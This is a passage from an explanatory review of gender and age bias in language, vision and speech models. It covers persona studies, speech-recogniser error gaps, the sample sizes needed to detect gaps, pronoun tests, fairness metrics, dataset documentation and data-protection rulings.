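The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, and each additional year added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or about 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and the model dates from 2024, but they could still matter if an employer used such scores to rank hundreds of similar applicants. Checking for gender and age bias separately can also miss them. An advantage for young women and an advantage for older men can partly cancel out when all women are compared with all men, even though the model scores a 60-year-old woman lower than a 60-year-old man.

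### Personas

Researchers and companies sometimes tell a model to answer as a member of a group, such as "a 70-year-old woman", to find out what real people might say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared such answers with those of 3,200 Americans. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions as, for example, a woman, a non-binary person or a Baby Boomer.

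The models' answers were often more like outsiders' imitations of a group than like answers from its members. When asked what life is like for a non-binary person in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons, across four models and six measures of similarity. On political questions, this also happened in about half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z.

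The personas' answers also varied much less than those of real people in the same groups. The researchers sorted 100 answers to each question into five categories, and GPT-4's answers usually fell into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one described using both "he" and "they". Raising the setting that controls randomness did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as diverse as people's.

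Someone who replaced a survey of older women with 100 answers from one persona could get the same opinion 100 times and conclude that older women agree. Gender and age aren't needed if the aim is only to collect varied ideas. In three of the four models, personas made from random personal details, such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, produced the widest range of answers.

Newer models still have trouble with age. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models that process images, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, to rate how pleasant 900 pictures were on a seven-point scale. They compared these ratings with those of 822 people aged 18 to 74. Without a persona, the models matched people's average ratings closely. Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average when told to answer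 as an older adult than when told to answer as a young adult.

The overall shift was small, at most about a quarter of a point, but it was larger and in the wrong direction for 54 pleasant pictures that the collection marks as sensitive. The older persona lowered their ratings by 0.85 points, whereas older people rated them 0.44 points higher than younger people did. The models' age differences barely correlated with the human ones but clearly correlated with one another, at 0.43. The models appear to portray older people in a similar way, as gloomier than older people's own ratings suggest. Only 41 participants were 60 or over, so the human figures for that group are rough, though the result held when the researchers included everyone over 50.

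Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar failure in models, which exaggerated how offensive women find comments. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ridoy and colleagues tested a persona that combined old age with a gender, so their results don't show how well a model would represent the views of a 70-year-old woman.

### Labelled datasets or ordinary text

Little of this behaviour seems to come from datasets with gender and age columns. Language models learn mainly from ordinary web text, and Wang and colleagues point out that this text rarely records who wrote it. Text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it, which could explain why a non-binary persona sounds like an outsider. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones and may cause the flattening.

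Stereotypes about age and gender are already present in models trained only on such text. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the more strongly GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, associated an occupation or social role with men, the more strongly it tended to associate it with old age. The correlation across 3,495 occupations and roles was 0.87, and eight other language models showed the same pattern. Ambilduke and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the speech models made similarly stereotyped choices when given a transcript and a stated age instead of a recording.

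Labelled data probably play a larger part in speech. Standard tests of audio models include recognising a speaker's gender, which requires recordings with gender labels. Holtermann and colleagues argue that developers who aim for high scores on these tests improve the ability that stereotyping by voice depends on. This is plausible, but neither they nor the other teams compared the answers of models trained with and without the labels, so nobody can yet say precisely how much the labels contribute. Later training also matters, since Occhipinti and colleagues found the exaggerated ratings only in instruction-tuned models.

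Removing the gender and age columns from language datasets would therefore leave most of these stereotypes in place. The tests that exposed them also required knowing the speakers' gender and the raters' age.

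## Testing systems across gender and age groups

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group of people. For example, a team testing a speech recogniser calculates separate word error rates for women and men instead of one rate for everyone. In the terms of the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, this tests group fairness. A test of intersectional fairness compares combinations of groups, such as older women and older men. A test of individual fairness checks whether similar speakers get similar results, without dividing them into groups.

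A group fairness test can find gaps only between the groups that a dataset labels. Suppose a dataset labels 500 speakers F and 500 M, and 15 of them are non-binary, seven labelled F and eight labelled M. If a speech recogniser gets 30% of the non-binary speakers' words wrong and 10% of everyone else's, the error rate is 10.3% for both labels. The test finds no gap and misses the higher error rate for non-binary speakers.

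### Speech recognisers and gender

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested two widely used recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on recordings in 19 languages from three datasets. They expressed the gap between groups A and B as a percentage of B's error rate:

gap = 100 × (error rate of A − error rate of B) / error rate of B

The two models performed better for women in some languages and for men in others, and the pattern also varied by dataset and model. On average, both models performed better for women in two of the three datasets. Differences in pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary explained little of the gender gaps in performance.

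Later tests have not found a consistent gap between women and men either. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compared the two groups in four datasets and found a significant difference in only one, where one model made more errors on women's speech. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), error rates were higher for men than for women in every analysis, but the difference was often not significant.

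Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems on Dutch, using binary gender labels. For most systems, factors such as gender and regional accent mattered less than how well people spoke Dutch or whether they had a severe speech impairment. The impairment result comes from recordings of one 35-year-old man, so it may not hold for others. Zhang and colleagues also found that company updates didn't always narrow the gaps, which means an old test result may not apply to the current version of a system.

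The release of Common Voice that Attanasio and colleagues used also had the label "other". They compared speakers with this label to men in five languages. In the table, a positive gap means more errors for speakers labelled "other" than for men.

| Language | Speakers labelled "other" | Gap, Whisper | Gap, SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | 4.7% | 52.8% |
| German | 17 | 37.2% | 17.2% |
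| English | 33 | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2.0% | 11.4% |
| French | 19 | 5.2% | −0.5% |

The models did worse for "other" speakers in seven of the ten comparisons, slightly better in two and equally well in one, although Sheppard and colleagues summarise the results as a significant drop in performance in every model. They also report 8 to 86 speakers per language, but 86 is a number of recordings, and no language had more than 42 speakers.

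Attanasio and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. Their significance test is also too lenient for such small groups. They drew 1,000 random samples from the recordings and compared the averages with a t-test. Drawing more samples makes a difference look more certain without adding any speakers, so even a chance difference among eight people can appear statistically significant.

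Newer error rates for transgender or non-binary speakers are hard to find, and Sheppard and colleagues still relied on this test in 2026.

Percentage gaps can also mislead. A gap of 10% is 0.2 percentage points if the men's error rate is 2%, but 2 points if it is 20%. Attanasio and colleagues therefore suggest counting how many recordings a system transcribes well enough to use. If a transcript is useless once more than 20% of the words are wrong, Whisper fails on 40% of women's Arabic recordings and half of men's, but on equal shares of women's and men's Dutch recordings. If users can tolerate an error rate of 40%, the Arabic gap disappears too.

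### How many speakers a test needs

Suppose word error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average for a random sample of n speakers then has a standard error of

10 / √n

which is 3.5 points for 8 speakers and 1.1 points for 80. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the average will contain the true value for the whole group in roughly 95% of samples.

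The number of speakers needed to detect a gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / gap²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (its power). Detecting a gap of 2 points requires 7.84 × 100 / 4 = 196 speakers.

| Speakers in the small group | Margin of error (95%) | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
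| 8 | ±6.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 80 | ±2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 196 | ±1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 784 | ±0.7 points | 1.0 point |

These figures assume the comparison group is large enough that its average is almost exact. If both groups are the same size, each needs twice as many speakers, or 392 for a 2-point gap.

If transgender and non-binary people made up 1.44% of recruits, as in Casual Conversations V2, a project would have to recruit about 13,600 people to include 196 from this group.

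The number of speakers needed also depends on how much they vary. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a standard deviation of 15 points, based on their analysis of Fairspeech. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gap takes 441 speakers.

Recording the same people for longer helps only a little, because it gives a more accurate error rate for each person but doesn't show how well the recogniser would work for others in the group. Herron and colleagues also recommend averaging each speaker's recordings before averaging the group. Suppose nine people record 10 clips each, with an error rate of 8%, and a tenth person records 110 clips, with a rate of 30%. The average over speakers is 10.2%, but the average over clips is 20.1%, because the tenth person recorded 110 of the 200 clips.

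One unusual speaker can distort the average for a small group. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026) tested a speech recogniser on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. Nine had error rates between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3.1% to 32.4%. The average was 9.9%, and it would have been about 8% without the speaker at 32.4%.

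Herron and colleagues suggest removing outliers, and in their own analysis dropped speakers more than three standard deviations from the average. Removing them makes the average more stable, but it may exclude the people for whom the system works worst. A fairness test should therefore report results with and without the outliers.

### Ways to test small groups

The most direct solution is to recruit members of the group deliberately. A team that advertises to non-binary people needs to recruit 196 of them, rather than 13,600 people from the general public. Knuples, Falenska and Miletić (2024) did this with text in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, collecting YouTube transcripts from transgender, cisgender and non-binary speakers. Recruiting through one community can make a sample narrow in other ways. Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Lived Experiences of Power and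 Agency*, note that the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus lacks variety in dialect. If a system made more errors on these speakers than on a national sample, accent could be the reason. The team should therefore recruit comparison speakers from the same region and record everyone in the same way.

Pooling existing datasets costs less but currently adds few speakers. Adding the 14 speakers from the Mid-Atlantic corpus and the one from Edinburgh Accents to the 80 or so in Casual Conversations V2 would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 3.1 points to only 2.9. The Palette of Transmasculine Voices can't be added because it is not licensed for testing AI systems.

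Pooled datasets may also differ in sound quality, topics and labels. In the African American English recordings, "age group 2" means 20 to 29 in the Washington, DC, part and 30 to 50 in three other parts. A safer method is to measure the gap between groups within each dataset and then average the gaps. This doesn't work for the Mid-Atlantic corpus, which has no cisgender speakers to compare with.

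Researchers can also pool small groups into one category, such as "other". Herron and colleagues accept this when it is the only way to get a usable sample, but they warn that it obscures the separate identities. Pooling can also hide a high error rate for one identity, because a low rate for another brings down the average.

Pooling is easier to justify for middle-aged adults, because voices change little in those years. Herron and colleagues use this to check the data. If a recogniser seems to do much worse for people aged 31 to 45 than for slightly older or younger adults, the age bands probably differ in something other than age.

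If a group is small, researchers can report its error rate with a margin of error instead of dropping it. Suppose eight non-binary speakers have an average error rate of 14%, compared with 10% for everyone else. If the margin of error puts the group's true rate between roughly 7% and 21%, the difference could be chance, but a true rate of 30% is unlikely. Other teams can later combine this result with their own. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* gives 95% ranges even for groups of fewer than ten speakers. The Fairspeech team could have done the same for the non-binary speakers it removed, as long as the results did not identify anyone.

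Qualitative research can find problems that an error rate doesn't measure. Hope and colleagues surveyed three non-binary people who communicate through speech-generating devices, which read typed or selected messages aloud. The participants answered the same open questions twice, a week apart, so they could add anything they noticed in between. One had chosen a voice because it was easy to understand, even though it didn't suit their identity. Another lowered the pitch of a standard voice, which their software had not always allowed. Participants also wanted regional accents and voices that listeners couldn't immediately identify as male or female.

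Interviews with three people can't show how common these problems are, but developers can add a pitch control without knowing this. Interviews can also help researchers decide what to measure in a larger test, because a standard test of a synthetic voice might measure only whether listeners understand it.

Another option is to study variation within one person's voice. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested speaker-recognition models on very different voices produced by the same person and found that the models performed poorly. This kind of test checks whether a system can handle a wide range of voices, and it doesn't require labelling anyone by gender. It doesn't show how often the system fails for transgender people in everyday use.

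### Older women

A system can look fair when tested separately by gender and by age but still fail people in one combination of the two. The table shows hypothetical word error rates for 1,000 speakers.

| | Under 65 | 65 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8% (380 speakers) | 24% (20 speakers) | 8.8% |
| Men | 9% (420 speakers) | 8% (180 speakers) | 8.7% |
| Everyone | 8.5% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

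The recogniser gets nearly a quarter of older women's words wrong, but comparing speakers by gender or age alone doesn't reveal this. Its error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points between women and men, and by 1.1 points between older and younger people. Older women make up only 5% of the women and 10% of the older speakers, so they barely affect the average for either group.

Twenty speakers are enough to detect a failure this large. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the older women is about 4.4 points, so their true rate is almost certainly far above 8%. A 2-point gap would be too small to detect with so few speakers.

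Real results also vary by the combination of gender and age. In Dutch studies that Herron and colleagues review, the gap between age groups was clearest among women, and the gap between genders was least clear among children.

Combining labels can also show that a gap has another cause. In Fairspeech, men's error rate was about twice women's. To explain this, the dataset's creators cited earlier work in which recognisers tended to do worse for men. Herron and colleagues point out that the men in the dataset were far more likely than the women to be African American. They ran three recognisers on the recordings and compared men only with women of the same age band, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. On average, the gender gap disappeared, and so did the unexplained gap for people aged 31 to 45. Black speakers still had higher error rates than others.

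Herron and colleagues conclude that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of gender or age in this dataset. That conclusion is too strong, because the matched groups were small and the results varied widely, with women doing much worse in some combinations and men in others. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The unmatched gap is still worth reporting because it shows how well the system served the men and women in the dataset, and the matched comparison helps explain the gap.

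Every added label creates more groups with fewer people in each. Two genders, four age bands and seven ethnic groups make 56 combinations. If a team tests each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect about three false alarms even if the system treats everyone equally. Herron and colleagues found that Whisper did worst for one small group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better for Native Hawaiian speakers overall than for Black speakers. They warn that such results may be mistaken. A team should choose the most important combinations in advance, and confirm any surprising result with new speakers.

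### Tests that vary pronouns and names

Some tests do not require recruiting participants. Researchers write a text about an invented person, change only the name or pronouns, and compare a language model's answers. Nobody has to disclose their gender, and any consistent difference between the answers must come from the changed words.

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) told models which pronouns a person uses and asked them to fill in a missing pronoun in a sentence about that person. The table shows how often five models chose the correct pronoun without seeing any worked examples.

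| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 86% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 89% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 16% | 24% | 47% |

In the original 2023 version of this test, models averaged 76% for "he" and "she", 31% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns. By 2025, the best models had nearly closed this gap. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably reflect trouble with the task itself, since it also failed on "he". With a few worked examples, it reached 78% for "he" and 93% for "xe".

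Tang and colleagues also reversed the task, giving models a sentence containing a name and a pronoun and asking whether the person was male, female or non-binary. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer for only 42% of people with a typically female name and the pronoun "he", compared with 92% for those with a typically male name and "she". The model may have relied on names, but the answer key is also questionable because it counts everyone who uses "he" as male and everyone who uses a neopronoun as non-binary, although some non-binary people use "he" or "she".

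*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models on rewriting whole texts, which is harder than filling in a blank. For the study, 100 people wrote 640 short texts, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each one in a journalistic or humorous style. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun that fitted a stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor.

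The models sometimes inferred the writer's gender too. GPT-4o's version of a text about a trip to the barber used "his" for the customer. Another text was by someone marrying a woman, and Gemini treated the writer as a man. Kotek and colleagues noticed these cases while checking the main results, so they don't give a separate rate for them.

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) tested 22 models with 11 sets of pronouns on seven measures. One measure used 100 maths problems, each in 11 versions that differed only in their pronouns. Most models' accuracy hardly changed between versions. In another test, models continued sentences such as "My friend is a doctor". They never used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one, and several strongly favoured "she". Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" in 72% of its answers about occupations, compared with 26% for "he" and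 2% for "they".

These tests cover models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. The number of prompts can also make the tests seem more thorough than they are. The task of guessing gender from a pronoun had 19,800 prompts, but Tang and colleagues made them by combining lists of names with a small set of sentence patterns. More prompts from the same pattern add little new evidence, as with extra recordings from one speaker.

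Pronoun-swapping tests have a more basic limit, because they change how a text describes someone but not how that person writes or speaks. Solving a maths problem about someone who uses "xe" doesn't show that a model can understand a non-binary user's own question, or that a speech recogniser can transcribe that user's voice. These tests are useful for finding misgendering in generated text, but testing whether a system serves some groups worse than others still requires real users.

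### Do the measures assume two equal sides?

Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that common measures of gender bias depend on binary thinking even when researchers don't intend it. Calado identifies two "myths": that bias is either present or absent, and that it is zero-sum, with two genders as symmetrical sides that researchers should balance. Calado mainly criticises work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. A typical test checks whether the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and a typical correction moves it to the midpoint. This balances the word between two genders but still leaves no place for a third. The test's score also doesn't distinguish an insult from a harmless association.

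Adding more genders to a measure doesn't make an even split a sensible goal, so the criticism also applies to some newer measures. Shan and colleagues include non-binary pronouns, but their score for sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" is still highest when pronouns are evenly split. The score excludes "they" because models use it so often. That leaves ten sets of pronouns, eight of them neopronouns, so a model would need to use neopronouns for 80% of the friends to get a perfect score. A model that used "he" and "she" equally often would score 0.6 out of 1.

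Their score for maths has a different fault. It is

1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

where both figures refer to the model's accuracy across the sets of pronouns. A model that solves 20% of the problems with every set scores 1. A model that solves 90% with half the sets and 100% with the other half scores 0.95, although it is far more useful to everyone.

The objection is weaker for word error rates. Every user of a speech recogniser wants it to get their words right, so equal accuracy is a reasonable goal, and a test can compare as many groups as the labels allow. Recognition can improve for women without getting worse for men, but a team that reports only the gap between them can also shrink it by making the system worse for the group it serves best. Publishing each group's error rate, with its margin of error, makes this visible and avoids reducing the result to "biased" or "unbiased".

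## Documenting and publishing labelled data

People who reuse a dataset depend on its creators' notes to interpret the labels. If the only note on gender is "gender: M/F", a later team can't tell whether the speakers chose those labels, whether a program assigned them, or how the creators handled people who fit neither label.

### What to write down

For both gender and age, the documentation should cover:

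- the source of the labels (self-reported, perceived or inferred) and their date
- the exact wording of the question
- the options, and whether people could choose several
- the number of people who didn't answer
- any recoding, such as merging groups or removing speakers
- what others may and may not do with the labels

Recoding is easy to overlook. Someone with only the Fairspeech files can't tell that the creators removed non-binary speakers, and someone comparing two releases of Common Voice might think that the contributors labelled "other" had left.

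Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a "data statement", a structured description of its contents. They borrowed the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers routinely describe the people they studied. Their template covers the age and gender of speakers and annotators. They interpret age as a person's age at the time of speaking or writing, which settles one ambiguity in a label such as "20s".

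"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" (Bender and Friedman, 2018) includes two sample statements that show how much its template leaves to the writer. For about 19,000 tweets from more than 1,500 accounts, Bender and Friedman note that they have no direct information about the gender of the people who wrote them. This is more useful than a guess because readers then know that the tweets can't support a comparison between genders. For 49 interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, they count 13 women and 36 men but don't explain how anyone determined the interviewees' gender.

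McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, ask dataset creators to name every category, specify whether people reported their own details or someone else estimated them, and give the dates when the data was produced and when it was collected. If nobody asked the speakers for these details, they recommend citing a survey of a similar population, such as Wikipedia editors, rather than guessing from names. The guide has no separate item for the wording of the question or for non-response, although its rule that creators should state what they don't know partly covers this.

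*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds questions about speech to an older template, Datasheets for Datasets. Sheppard and colleagues cite it for the view that speakers' own labels are preferable to a third party's. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues caution that a datasheet can inform an ethical decision but can't replace one. A dataset creator could fill in every field accurately and still publish a label that endangers a speaker.

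### A poor entry and a better one

Suppose a team records 600 people to test speech recognisers and, in its first draft of the documentation, describes their gender as "gender: M/F". This description is too short, and it is wrong because 37 of the 600 gave a different answer or none. The table gives a better version and includes an entry for age.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | The speaker's current gender, in their own view. We did not ask about sex at birth. |
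| Source | Speakers filled in an online form on the day of recording, between March and June 2026. |
| Question | "What is your gender? Tick all that apply. You can skip this question." |
| Options | Woman; man; non-binary; another term (text box); prefer not to say |
| Answers | 301 women, 262 men and 14 non-binary people. Another 15 preferred not to say, and 8 skipped the question. |
| Recoding | The non-binary group includes five people who also ticked "woman" or "man", and two who wrote another term and agreed to this grouping. We removed nobody and did not guess missing answers. |
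| Age | Year of recording minus the year of birth that the speaker gave, so it may be one year too high. Six people gave no year. Our bands are 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65–74, and 75 or over. |
| Access | The public files contain recordings and transcripts, without gender or age. Researchers can apply for the labels. |
| Permitted uses | Comparing error rates between groups. Users may not build or test programs that predict gender or age, or try to identify speakers. |
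| Corrections | Speakers can write to us to change or withdraw their answers. |

A reader can now work out that 23 speakers, about 4%, have no gender label, and that a comparison of women with men leaves out both them and the 14 non-binary speakers. Five people gave two answers, and a reader who would rather count them in both groups knows what to ask the team for.

The creators of an older dataset may not be able to answer all these questions. They can still write, for example, "Every speaker is labelled M or F. We do not know who assigned the labels or whether any non-binary people took part." Bender and Friedman consider such retrospective statements valuable even if incomplete.

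### What reviewers check

Researchers usually submit papers to the main NLP conferences through ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They fill in a responsible research checklist, where they state, among other things, whether they documented the demographic groups in their data, whether they used existing datasets as the creators intended, and how they checked for information that identifies people.

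The organisers introduced the checklist in December 2021 to "inform and educate" (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*, 2021). The completed checklist now appears with each accepted paper, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). But reviewers who find an incomplete checklist should tell the editors rather than ask for a full ethics review (ACL Rolling Review, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*).

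The checklist doesn't guarantee good documentation of gender. A team whose paper contains only "gender: M/F" could truthfully answer that it had documented the demographic groups in its data. Authors can also leave the spaces for explaining their answers blank, as in the checklist for one paper from a 2026 conference, which gives no explanation for the answers on intended use, identifying information and demographic groups.

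Stricter rules could cause problems of their own. In 2018, Bender and Friedman imagined that the ACL would propose compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopt a detailed standard two years later. In their scenario, researchers from under-represented regions then have more papers rejected for inadequate statements, while other researchers stop creating datasets because reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier. The scenario is fictional, but it is a reason to require a few essential facts, such as the source of the labels, before requiring a long form.

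### When one speaker is easy to identify

Detailed labels can also expose members of small groups. For example, anyone can download Edinburgh Accents, which has one identifiable queer speaker. Someone who knows that a queer friend took part could find that friend's recordings and any other information the files contain about them.

A group of 14 isn't much safer if users can combine several labels. Suppose the team with 600 speakers published each person's gender, age band and region, with five age bands and four regions. This makes 20 combinations of age and region. If speakers are spread evenly, each combination has about 15 women. But the chance that a particular non-binary speaker shares a combination with none of the other 13 is

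(19/20)¹³ ≈ 0.51

so about seven of the 14 would be the only non-binary person of their age band and region.

Leaving out a small count doesn't help if readers can work it out by subtraction. A team that reports 100 speakers, including 52 women and 47 men, reveals that one speaker is in neither group. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend giving ranges when groups are small, and publishing demographic figures for the whole dataset instead of attaching labels to individuals.

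Publishing gender and age only as figures for the whole dataset protects speakers, but it prevents other researchers from comparing error rates between groups, which is the best reason to collect the labels. The dataset's creators could instead keep the labels private and run the comparison themselves. A developer would send them its system's transcripts of the recordings, and they would return an error rate for each group. They would still have to withhold the rate for any group with only one speaker, because it would describe that person.

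If a dataset has only one non-binary speaker, its creators should also ask that speaker how to handle their data. The consent form can't include a warning that someone will be the only one, because nobody knows this until recruitment ends. At that point, the creators can explain the risk and let the person choose between publishing the label, keeping it private and withdrawing the recording. Moving the speaker into the women's or men's group without asking would misgender them, and removing them without mentioning it would be a form of erasure.

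### Licences and access

Creators can limit who gets a dataset, what people do with it, or both. The table shows the terms that Sheppard and colleagues report for five speech datasets.

| Dataset | Who can get it | Training AI models | Testing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Casual Conversations V2 | Anyone | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Fairspeech | Anyone | Not allowed | Allowed |
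| Palette of Transmasculine Voices (PTMV) | Anyone | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech (MAGES) | People who first meet the lead researcher | Allowed | Allowed |

A test-only licence bars companies from training a gender detector on the recordings. It also bars them from using the recordings to improve a speech recogniser that works poorly for the same speakers, so they need other data to fix any problem they find. If the licence prohibits only training, a company could still use the labels to test a gender detector it had trained on other data. Creators should therefore name the uses they want to prohibit. McMillan-Major and Bender add that if access to a dataset is restricted, its licence should require anyone who hosts a copy to apply the same restrictions.

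The PTMV creators recruited speakers through two private Facebook groups for queer people in the Twin Cities area of Minnesota and through personal contacts. They paid each speaker $50. Of the 47 people who responded, 31 were eligible and 20 made recordings. Speakers had to be adults who identified as masculine, spoke English natively and had grown up in the area, which limited differences in accent.

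*The Development and Description of a Palette of Transmasculine Voices* (2024) describes the corpus as "open and available to clinicians and researchers", but Sheppard and colleagues explain that it is intended for clinical use, such as giving people in voice training a range of masculine voices to imitate. This restriction fits the recruitment flyer, which described a study on voice therapy for transgender people, so speakers had no reason to expect that a company would test products on their voices.

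However, a published table lists each PTMV speaker's gender, exact age and ethnicity, and no two speakers have the same combination. A member of one of the Facebook groups might recognise someone from these details. Age bands would have reduced the risk without making the recordings less useful in therapy.

The creator of MAGES recruited in a similar way but chose different terms of use. Anyone who wants the recordings must first discuss their plans with the creator, and may then train models on them. Researchers have used the corpus to build synthetic voices for gender-diverse people. By discussing each request, the creator can tell a project like that from a program for detecting transgender people, whereas a general permission to train models would cover both. But access depends on one person's time and judgement, so the corpus needs a plan for who will handle requests later.

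In a related study, the same researcher tried labels that are more precise than categories. Sixteen speakers rated their gender identity on three separate scales from 0 to 100, one each for male, female and "other", then did the same for their gender expression. The three scores did not have to add up to 100. The six scores can describe someone who is partly a man and partly something else, but they are also likely to be unique to that person, so they are safer in a restricted dataset than in a public one.

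*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) introduces a corpus from 196 transmasculine people, with 66 audio recordings and a questionnaire that includes items on vocal health. A public file linking the answers to the recordings would reveal information about speakers' vocal health as well as their gender. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language technology and queer people, describes a German dataset that uses podcasts and videos by people who publicly identify as queer. Telling an audience that they are queer does not mean these speakers agreed to appear in a labelled speech dataset.

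### Data-protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone whom others could reasonably identify. It still applies after names are deleted if someone could recognise a speaker by their voice or an unusual combination of labels. Dataset creators need a legal basis for collecting the data, such as consent. They must tell people the purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep the data accurate.

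The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation, among other subjects. Gender and age are not on the list, but a record that someone is transgender may reveal something about their health, and some people mention their sexual orientation when they describe their gender. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the extra protection can also cover data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. A cautious team would therefore treat transgender status and free-text answers as sensitive.

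Two rulings by the same court in 2025 concern gender fields directly. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), a French association challenged SNCF Connect, which sells train tickets online, for making customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company wanted the titles so that it could address customers in the usual way. In January, the court ruled that this was not essential to selling a ticket, since the company could use a greeting without a title. Some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, but the court held that this did not justify collecting every customer's title.

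The company could still argue that it had a legitimate interest in the titles. The court ruled that this argument fails if the company did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it collected more than was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweigh the interest, for instance because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

The ruling makes it risky to collect gender data out of habit, a practice Larson opposes on ethical and scientific grounds, but it doesn't ban questions about gender. A fairness test with volunteers who know its purpose is very different from a compulsory field on a ticket form. The reasoning about night trains also supports asking a sample of volunteers instead of every user, because a need that concerns some people doesn't justify collecting everyone's data.

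*Deldits* (C-247/23) concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary. The authorities had granted him asylum because he was transgender, but registered him as female. They refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. In March 2025, the court ruled that an authority must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity. It may ask for reasonable evidence, but it can't require proof of surgery.

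The case was about a public register, but the GDPR's right to correction isn't limited to public registers. A speaker listed under the wrong gender in a dataset could plausibly rely on the same reasoning, although countries can restrict this right where corrections would seriously impair research. The court also judged accuracy by the purpose for which an authority collects the data, which makes documentation legally useful. A man labelled "F" has a stronger argument that the label is wrong if the column is just called "gender" than if it is described as annotators' guesses, because "F" may be an accurate record of a guess.

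Corrections are easier if the creators know who has the data. The GDPR requires them to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The MAGES team can email everyone who has received the recordings. The creators of a dataset that anyone can download may only be able to publish a new version, which existing users may not notice.

### Has the field changed?

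Devinney and colleagues give the best measure of how NLP researchers handled gender up to 2021. They read 176 papers on gender bias in two batches.

| Finding | 126 earlier papers | 50 later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Used a binary model of gender | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| Did not clearly define gender | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| Acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method | About a fifth | About a third |

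The share of papers that treat gender as binary fell, but the comparison is rough. Devinney and colleagues took the earlier papers mostly from the bibliographies of previous surveys, while the later ones were a random sample of 50 from a keyword search. The change of method or chance could explain some of the fall. The share of papers without a clear definition hardly changed. Nine of the later papers included more than two genders at least in theory, but more than half of these had trouble doing so in practice, for example because few non-binary people took part.

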